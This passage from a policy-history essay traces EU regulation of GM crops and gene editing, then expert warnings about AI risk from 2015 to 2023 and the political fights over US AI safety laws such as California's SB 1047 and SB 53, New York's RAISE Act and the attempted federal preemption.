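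Medical biotechnology also continued, with much more public support, though it still met some opposition. *From Streets to Suites* examines how the German movement against genetic engineering affected decisions inside pharmaceutical companies. The chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with GM bacteria near Frankfurt, but production began only in 1998, after years of protests and lawsuits. By then, patients in Germany had long been using insulin made this way elsewhere.

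Outside Europe, farmers kept adopting GM crops. The area planted with them worldwide grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to more than 200 million by 2023. European demand affected some exporters, and Bonny suggests that Brazil at first avoided GM crops more to protect its exports than because Brazilians opposed them. Brazil later became the world's second-largest grower of GM crops.

### From the WTO ruling to gene editing

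In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had applied a de facto moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, and that the resulting "undue delay" broke trade rules. It also ruled against nine bans by six countries because the bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. Approvals had already resumed before the ruling, and the ruling could not require supermarkets to stock GM products.

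Most of the later approvals were for imports of food and feed, and governments remained divided about them. Tiberghien and Papic describe the voting on GM products after 2004 as an "implosion" of the EU's committee system. Ministers repeatedly failed to reach the required majority for or against approval, so the Commission approved the products itself and took the blame.

The EU stopped trying to make governments agree on whether to grow GM crops. A 2015 directive lets each country ban cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy or land use. Within months, seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, used it to exclude the only GM crop then grown in the EU, a Monsanto Bt maize approved in 1998. In 2023 farmers in Spain and Portugal planted a little under 50,000 hectares of it, about a third of the 2013 peak. That was less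 than 1% of the EU's maize. American farmers plant more than 70 million hectares of GM crops.

Since 1998 the EU has approved only one other GM crop for planting, a potato for industrial starch made by the German company BASF. The approval process took more than 13 years and ended in 2010. BASF withdrew the potato from the European market in 2012 and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

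European governments have been more open to gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. In 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for these "new genomic techniques," and negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on its terms in December 2025.

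The agreement divides the plants into two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come about in nature or through ordinary breeding. These plants are exempt from most GM rules, and only their seed needs a label, not the food made from them. The second category covers plants with more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and countries can still ban their cultivation. The negotiators also kept plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides out of the first category, so the traits that started the fight in the 1990s remain under the stricter rules.

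The seed labels will let organic farmers avoid edited plants, which they are not allowed to use. Supermarkets and shoppers will find it harder to avoid them, because food in the first category will look the same on the shelf as any other. A retailer that wanted to exclude this food would have to trace ingredients back to the seed, much as the supermarket Iceland did with soybeans in 1998.

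## Expert warnings about AI and the official response, 2015 to 2023

Like the earlier warnings about recombinant DNA, the first organized warnings about artificial intelligence came from people who worked in the field. But the biologists of 1974 ran their own laboratories, while many leading AI researchers worked for companies that hoped to profit from the technology. These researchers could sign letters or threaten to quit, but few could halt a project on their own.

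### Early letters and the revolt at Google

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and useful, but did not call for any work to stop. The signers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of Google's DeepMind laboratory, and researchers who later disagreed sharply about the danger, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. CSER, a research center at Cambridge University, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by January 11. On January 15, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced $10 million in grants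 for the research the letter recommended.

The request was easy to grant because nobody lost anything by it, but granting it did not slow AI development. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because he worried about leaving advanced AI to Google, so his concern also led to another AI developer.

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which proposes "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." Such weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. The signers argued that because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, every major army could soon make them cheaply and terrorists would eventually get them. They also feared that a public backlash against AI weapons would hurt the rest of their field. Communications of the ACM (2015)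 reported that they wanted to "help move the UN talks along."

Those talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any member government can block a decision. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 member states again failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

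In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company to decide within about three months not to renew a Pentagon contract. News reports revealed in March that Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology." The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. On June 1 a Google executive told the staff that the company would let the contract run out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work.

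The employees took their demand to Google, which could grant it without anyone else's agreement. Google was competing for a small number of AI specialists, and the contract earned it very little compared with advertising. But the Pentagon gave the work to other companies, including Palantir, and expanded Maven. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. The revolt slowed Google's military work for several years but probably had little effect on the Pentagon's.

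### The pause letter of March 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write fluent answers on almost any subject, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. On March 14, 2023, the company released GPT-4, a much more capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, eight days later.

The signers asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data.) They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable," and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. The letter's other requests to governments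 included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm that AI causes.

This demand was much more specific than anything in the 2015 research letter, and narrower than many people assumed. The organizers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on sale. But "more powerful than GPT-4" was a poor threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing it had used, so an outside inspector could not have determined which projects exceeded the threshold.

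More than 1,100 people had signed by the first day, according to Fortune (2023), and the count eventually reached 31,810. The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Few came from the leading laboratories.

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though this may have been convenient timing more than a concession. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date, and xAI released a chatbot that November. Aguirre (2024) concluded in *The Pause Letter*, written for the organizers a year later, that the companies had, if anything, sped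 up.

Unlike the biologists of 1974, the AI signers were mostly asking other people to stop. Those people worked for companies that were competing for customers and had to satisfy private investors. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, told Analytics India Magazine that "we can't get them to voluntarily pause," and suggested that society build a "pause button" to use if AI became much more dangerous.

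Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of the letter's signers for an article in Communications of the ACM and found that many had neither expected nor wanted a pause. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators or get the public's attention. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal had been to make worrying about AI respectable, because people feared being called "Luddite scaremongers."

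At least some signers did not invent this motive after the six months had run out, though an organizer whose main demand has failed has an obvious reason to say that he wanted something else. Struckman and Kupiec published their longer account by early June 2023, less than halfway through the period.

Experts disagreed about what the six-month pause letter had achieved. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Russell compared the letter to an email from approaching aliens that governments had finally read. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, but also reports that the technology investor Reid Hoffman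 thought it had hurt its own cause.

### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of the three leading AI laboratories at the time, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. Bengio also signed, as did Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely.

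Hendrycks deliberately kept the statement short. He told Roose that a menu of 30 possible policies "dilutes the message," and that many people in the industry had expressed such concerns only in private. A laboratory head could sign without promising to do anything, and Altman was by then already calling publicly for regulation. People with very different politics could sign too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben alongside Bill Gates and executives from Microsoft and Google.

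The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement although he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read it as a ranking that put AI among risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over." He was surprised when newspapers put extinction in their headlines, and decided he should "learn not to sign on to group statements."

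The signatures were good evidence that fear of advanced AI was no longer a fringe opinion. They were weaker evidence that the signers agreed on the danger. They did not show agreement on a remedy, and the statement proposed no measure for legislators to vote on.

The statement did change how officials talked. In March, people in the White House briefing room had laughed when a reporter asked about a prediction that AI would kill everyone. When the question came up again after the statement, nobody laughed, according to the newsletter *AI 14*. The UN Secretary-General said that "we must take these warnings seriously," the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 11* reported.

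### What governments did in 2023

Four official responses followed within about eight months of the pause letter. Only the executive order bound companies to do anything.

| Response | What bound companies | What people promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearings, from May | Nothing | A licensing system for advanced AI |
| White House commitments, July | Nothing | Safety tests, better security, labels on AI-made content |
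| Executive order, October | Reports to the government on the largest training projects | Standards and guidance from federal agencies |
| Bletchley summit, November | Nothing | International cooperation, and access for government testers |

Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16 that the government should license the most capable models. Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in July. In September the subcommittee's leaders, one from each party, published an outline for a licensing law, but Congress never enacted one.

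On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted commitments they had negotiated with the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. They agreed to have new models tested before release by people inside and outside the company, to guard the models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-made images and sound. Several already did some of this, and none agreed to slow down. The government could not fine a company for ignoring the commitments, although regulators might have been able to accuse it of deceiving customers if it flagrantly broke a promise.

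President Biden's order of October 30 used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets presidents demand information from industry. A company had to report any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate the operations, C, from the number of adjustable values in the model, N, and the number of word fragments it learns from, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

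A model with one trillion adjustable values, trained on 15 trillion word fragments, would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule applied to future models, though the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers of covered models had to describe how they protected them from theft and share the results of safety tests. They did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission, so the order did little to slow AI development. Most of its other instructions required federal agencies to write guidance on matters from fraud to hiring. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

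Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in which they agreed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. The declaration has no enforcement provisions. Several governments and companies also agreed voluntarily that officials could test new models before release. Britain set up an institute that still does this testing.

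### How much the warnings mattered

The extinction statement came too late to explain the first official steps. Roose reported that day that the laboratory heads had already met Biden and that Altman had already testified. The pause letter came before those steps, and Tegmark linked the Senate hearings to it. But ChatGPT came before both the letter and the hearings, and millions of people, including senators, had tried it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, opened it by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written and software read aloud in an imitation of his voice. Congress would probably have held hearings that year without any letter.

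The European Union had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and a federal standards agency had finished a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Much of Biden's order continued this work on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection.

The content of the response is better evidence of the warnings' influence than its timing. The 2022 blueprint is about harm to individuals from automated decisions, such as unfair treatment by a hiring program. The 2023 order also covers AI that could help someone make a biological weapon or that could evade human control. The people who signed the letters and testified had been describing these dangers. But the warnings were not the only influence on Biden, who became more concerned after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, according to an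 aide.

Britain is the strongest case for influence. On March 29, 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter, its government published a plan for AI that was meant to encourage innovation and included no new law. Over the next ten weeks, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the extinction statement appeared, and by June 7 Sunak had announced a safety summit. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in the industry, and the private meeting may have influenced him more than the statement did.

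In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT probably opened the policy window, and the warnings affected which problems officials tried to deal with while it was open.

### Whether it was a technology panic

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023, Grady and Castro advised governments to hold off on new laws aimed at AI that generates text and images. They argued that fears about new technologies follow a predictable cycle. In their account, a few alarmists spread worry about a tool that hardly anyone has used, the press and politicians repeat the warnings until fear peaks, and the fear fades as the public learns that the tool is useful. They placed generative AI in the "rising panic" stage.

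Grady and Castro cite nineteenth-century newspapers that blamed novels for suicides and murders, and a physician who blamed jazz for tooth decay in 1927. But they chose technologies whose critics look foolish today. A list that began with asbestos and leaded gasoline would suggest the opposite lesson. One of their cases is also less one-sided than they imply. American musicians worried that recordings would destroy their livelihoods, and in 1942 their union banned its members from making them. The union lifted the ban in return for royalties.

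The cycle predicts that worry will fall as people get used to the technology. It has not fallen so far among the people who know AI best. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow the automation of AI research.

Persistent worry can still be mistaken. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after the pause letter, humanity has not gone extinct and US unemployment is only 4.3%. This is only mild evidence against the letter's signers, who were worried about systems that nobody had built yet. The article also accuses most of the "doomers" of retreating from warnings of extinction to warnings of mass unemployment. That is unfair to the pause letter, whose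 signers had already asked in 2023 whether we should "automate away all the jobs."

### Whether the warnings served the companies

Other critics found it suspicious that people building AI were warning about it. The Columbia Journalism Review summarized the complaint that industry leaders were exaggerating the danger to make themselves look powerful and responsible. An essay in The Wire Science argued that it costs a company far less to discuss a hypothetical threat than to fix the harm its products already do. Some also suspected that Altman wanted licenses because they would keep smaller competitors out.

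The evidence weighs against the suspicion that AI companies wanted licenses to protect their position. They got no licensing system, and Biden's order exempted everyone who was not training an enormous model. OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 against classing its general-purpose models as high-risk, and by early 2024 Aguirre was accusing large technology companies of "aggressively lobbying against regulation." A company that wanted strict rules for its own protection would have had little reason to lobby against them.

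The same record supports the complaint that the warnings required little sacrifice. Executives signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing, then kept developing AI. But the executives' interests don't explain why Hinton left Google or why academics such as Russell signed. Whether a warning is correct also doesn't depend on whether the person giving it benefits.

### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

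In June 2023 the linguist Emily Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, biased systems and wasted energy. If attention is limited, as Downs thought, talk of extinction might leave less for existing problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then rated their concern about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present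 harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Because the researchers assigned the headlines, the comparison is a fair test of the effect of reading them. But a few headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage. Survey respondents can also worry about every risk at once, while a minister planning a two-day summit has to leave some out. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

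Biden's order deals at length with discrimination and workers' rights, but Bletchley's agenda was mostly about the most advanced models. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, protested that the summit had neglected the people AI was already affecting. US Vice President Kamala Harris partly took their side in a speech in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it is not "existential" for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts off his health care.

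Extinction messages may also fail to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these messages have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect the danger to their own lives. In their review of opinion research and their own message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

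## Industry opposition and the fight over AI laws, 2024 and 2025

At the end of 2023, nearly all of AI companies' safety commitments were voluntary. When state legislators began to write legal duties with penalties, companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement, including OpenAI and Google, opposed the most ambitious bill. The studies of US policy by Gilens and Page and by Enns found that organized groups had clear influence, but don't explain when business wins and when it loses.

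### Why business does better when few people are watching

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) summed up a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He calls bargaining over issues that few voters follow "quiet politics." Politicians lose no votes by siding with companies on these issues. Officials also defer to the companies' expertise and often leave the details to committees that include managers. When the press takes up an issue, politicians start to worry about voters, and the companies' technical knowledge counts for less.

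*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) qualified this argument a decade later. Companies lose influence when they disagree with each other, but they can win a public fight if they stay united and find a good message. Swiss business associations did this when they persuaded voters that an inheritance tax would put small firms out of business. Companies also have what political scientists call structural power. A government that depends on an industry's investment, as Ireland's does on American technology companies, has to consider that industry's wishes even without lobbying.

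Some evidence supports the theory. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. The issues that unite American business are often ones that voters notice. But Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) points out that an issue's salience can change, because the two sides work to raise or lower it. This makes the theory harder to use for predicting outcomes than for explaining them afterward.

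The role of expertise is also less clear in AI than the theory implies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments about AI that companies, universities and others sent to US federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling their information. But public comments are the most visible form of lobbying, and quiet politics mostly takes place in private meetings.

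### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At the time, no known model was thought to have cost that much. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters.

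Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and build in a way to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from crimes the model committed with little human supervision. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

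The bill would have required an independent auditor to check compliance every year and developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state, and required cloud computing companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered a company to stop.

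SB 1047 could have acted as a brake, because it would have let the state go to court over the release of a dangerous model. But it was much milder than the licensing system Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and would not have needed permission to train or release a model.

### Who supported and opposed it

The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio and a large union of service workers also supported it. OpenAI, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Critics argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the original developer might be liable for what others did with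 them. The AI Alliance, an industry group quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, said the bill would also slow safety work by limiting access to advanced models.

The American Prospect reported in August 2024 that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to Governor Gavin Newsom. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, also hired one with ties to him. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day.

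The magazine calculated that three of the eight, whose districts include parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies, including gifts from employees. That was nearly half of what their largest contributors had given. The figure doesn't show that the money changed anyone's position, because these members also represent the people who work for the companies.

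Businesses were divided over the bill. Wiener amended it in August, partly to satisfy Anthropic, which then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, endorsed the bill a few days before the final vote.

Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes and presents them favorably in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The most important one limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The earlier version would have let the state penalize a developer for a bad safety plan before anything went wrong. The amended bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that disasters would not happen. The amendments removed a planned agency, the Frontier Model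 Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false statements. But they added a requirement that developers publish their safety plans and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed.

### How the wording of polls changed the result

Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. The sponsors commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which described a law that would make companies test powerful AI for catastrophic risks, such as shutting down the power grid, but gave no argument against the law. In July, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, included arguments from both sides.

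In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with very different results. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told voters that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state. He then said the bill would make "small startup companies" pay up to tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats," and that companies might leave California. He gave no argument for the bill. The description was also misleading, because a company that could not spend $100 million training a model, or $10 million modifying one, had no duties as a developer.

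To settle the dispute, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. The results appeared in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll (2024) | What voters heard first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | The case for the bill | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
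| Rosenblatt, August | The case against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The September poll is the best of the four, because each side could object to the other's wording. It shows most Californians favored the bill once someone had described it to them. But support differed by almost 50 points between the two one-sided polls, so many people probably had no firm opinion before the interview.

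None of these questions measured how much voters cared. AIPI itself described AI as less salient than other political issues. Newsom could therefore expect few people to vote against him over a veto, even if most voters wanted him to sign.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The bill passed both houses easily, with 48 votes in favor in the 80-member Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override requires two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

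Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would give people "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model even for harmless tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not rule out a state law.

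The complaint about use raises a real disagreement over whether to regulate AI's uses or its developers. Someone worried about a hiring program's mistakes will want to regulate hiring programs, however small, while someone worried that a very capable model could help make a biological weapon will want rules for the developer, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Senator Wiener's office replied that the message criticized the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, and that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions in the United States.

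Newsom's later decisions suggest that the threshold was not the main obstacle. A year after the veto, he signed a law that uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. That law demands far less of developers than the vetoed bill did. Its sponsors could also cite a report by experts he had appointed, which gave him a better reason to sign, so his veto message may have been sincere.

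The AI industry's importance to California's economy probably gave it influence too. Newsom noted early in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put California's position as the global center of innovation "at tremendous risk."

The case only partly fits Culpepper's theory. Few voters were following the bill, but lobbying did not stop it in the legislature. Lobbying succeeded with the governor, who could block the bill alone.

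### What survived in California and New York

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that leading researchers would help the state design better rules. Their report came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists further concessions made in the legislature. Legislators dropped outside audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which a company faced the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million.

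Anthropic supported SB 53, and Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes after the technology industry lobbied her, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. On December 19, she signed the bill on the condition that legislators amend it the next year, as state practice allows. She wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,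 2026).

The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the original text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that much of the new version comes almost word for word from SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
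| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks | No special protection |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

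(Both laws that passed also require a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.)

Some clauses in SB 53 resemble those in SB 1047 but are weaker. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a theft as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the report would come too late to prevent the first harm.

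SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, though, because California can now fine a large company for failing to publish a safety plan or for breaking the one it published. SB 1047 in its final form allowed civil penalties against developers only after harm or an imminent threat. The change turns promises of the kind companies made to the White House in 2023 into legal duties. But each company writes its own plan and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

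These laws give officials and the public information they might use later. The laws don't require any developer to wait, so they probably do very little to slow AI.

### How Congress refused to ban state AI laws

Federal policy, meanwhile, was moving away from regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes how Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, returned in May 2025 to argue that his industry didn't need it.

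Because there were no federal rules to replace, the industry's main concern became state laws. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax and budget bill that would also have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress normally sets a national standard when it preempts state law, but this clause did not include one.

The choice of a budget bill was deliberate, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget bills may contain only measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so the Senate version would have withheld broadband money from states that regulated AI. This was also a nearly pure example of quiet politics, since it was a short technical clause in a bill that most people knew for its tax cuts.

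It did not stay quiet. State attorneys general from both parties objected, and so did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions and musicians. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, credits Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, with helping to mobilize the opposition by calling the ban a gift to Silicon Valley. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed the clause, and that Republicans did by 50% to 31%. (The organization was campaigning against the ban.)

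Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, then abandoned it because she thought it still endangered laws that protect children and musicians. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose.

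Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the vice president could break a tie, so the coalition needed only four Republican senators to win the vote if every Democrat joined them. To pass a law of its own, it would have needed 60 senators, a majority in the House and the signature of a president who opposed regulation.

Its members also wanted different things. Tran cites Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican who proposed audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist who proposed a tax on robots. Governors wanted to keep their own powers, however they planned to use them. All of them could support leaving the states alone without agreeing on a single rule for AI companies.

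Greater public attention helped defeat the ban, but it was not the only cause. Governors and attorneys general would have defended their authority even if no voter had heard of the clause, and they are much more powerful than a technology company's usual opponents.

In the autumn, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the yearly defense bill and failed again. Some of the industry's investors had meanwhile begun to fund super PACs for the 2026 elections. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened states' broadband money again.

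A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the threat's effect depended on the courts and on how much states needed the money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Alston & Bird noted. Cooley's lawyers told companies in March 2026 that both state laws remained in force until Congress or a court acted. The threat may still have led legislators to drop or weaken other bills, but nobody can count how many.

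### Europe's AI Act and its delays

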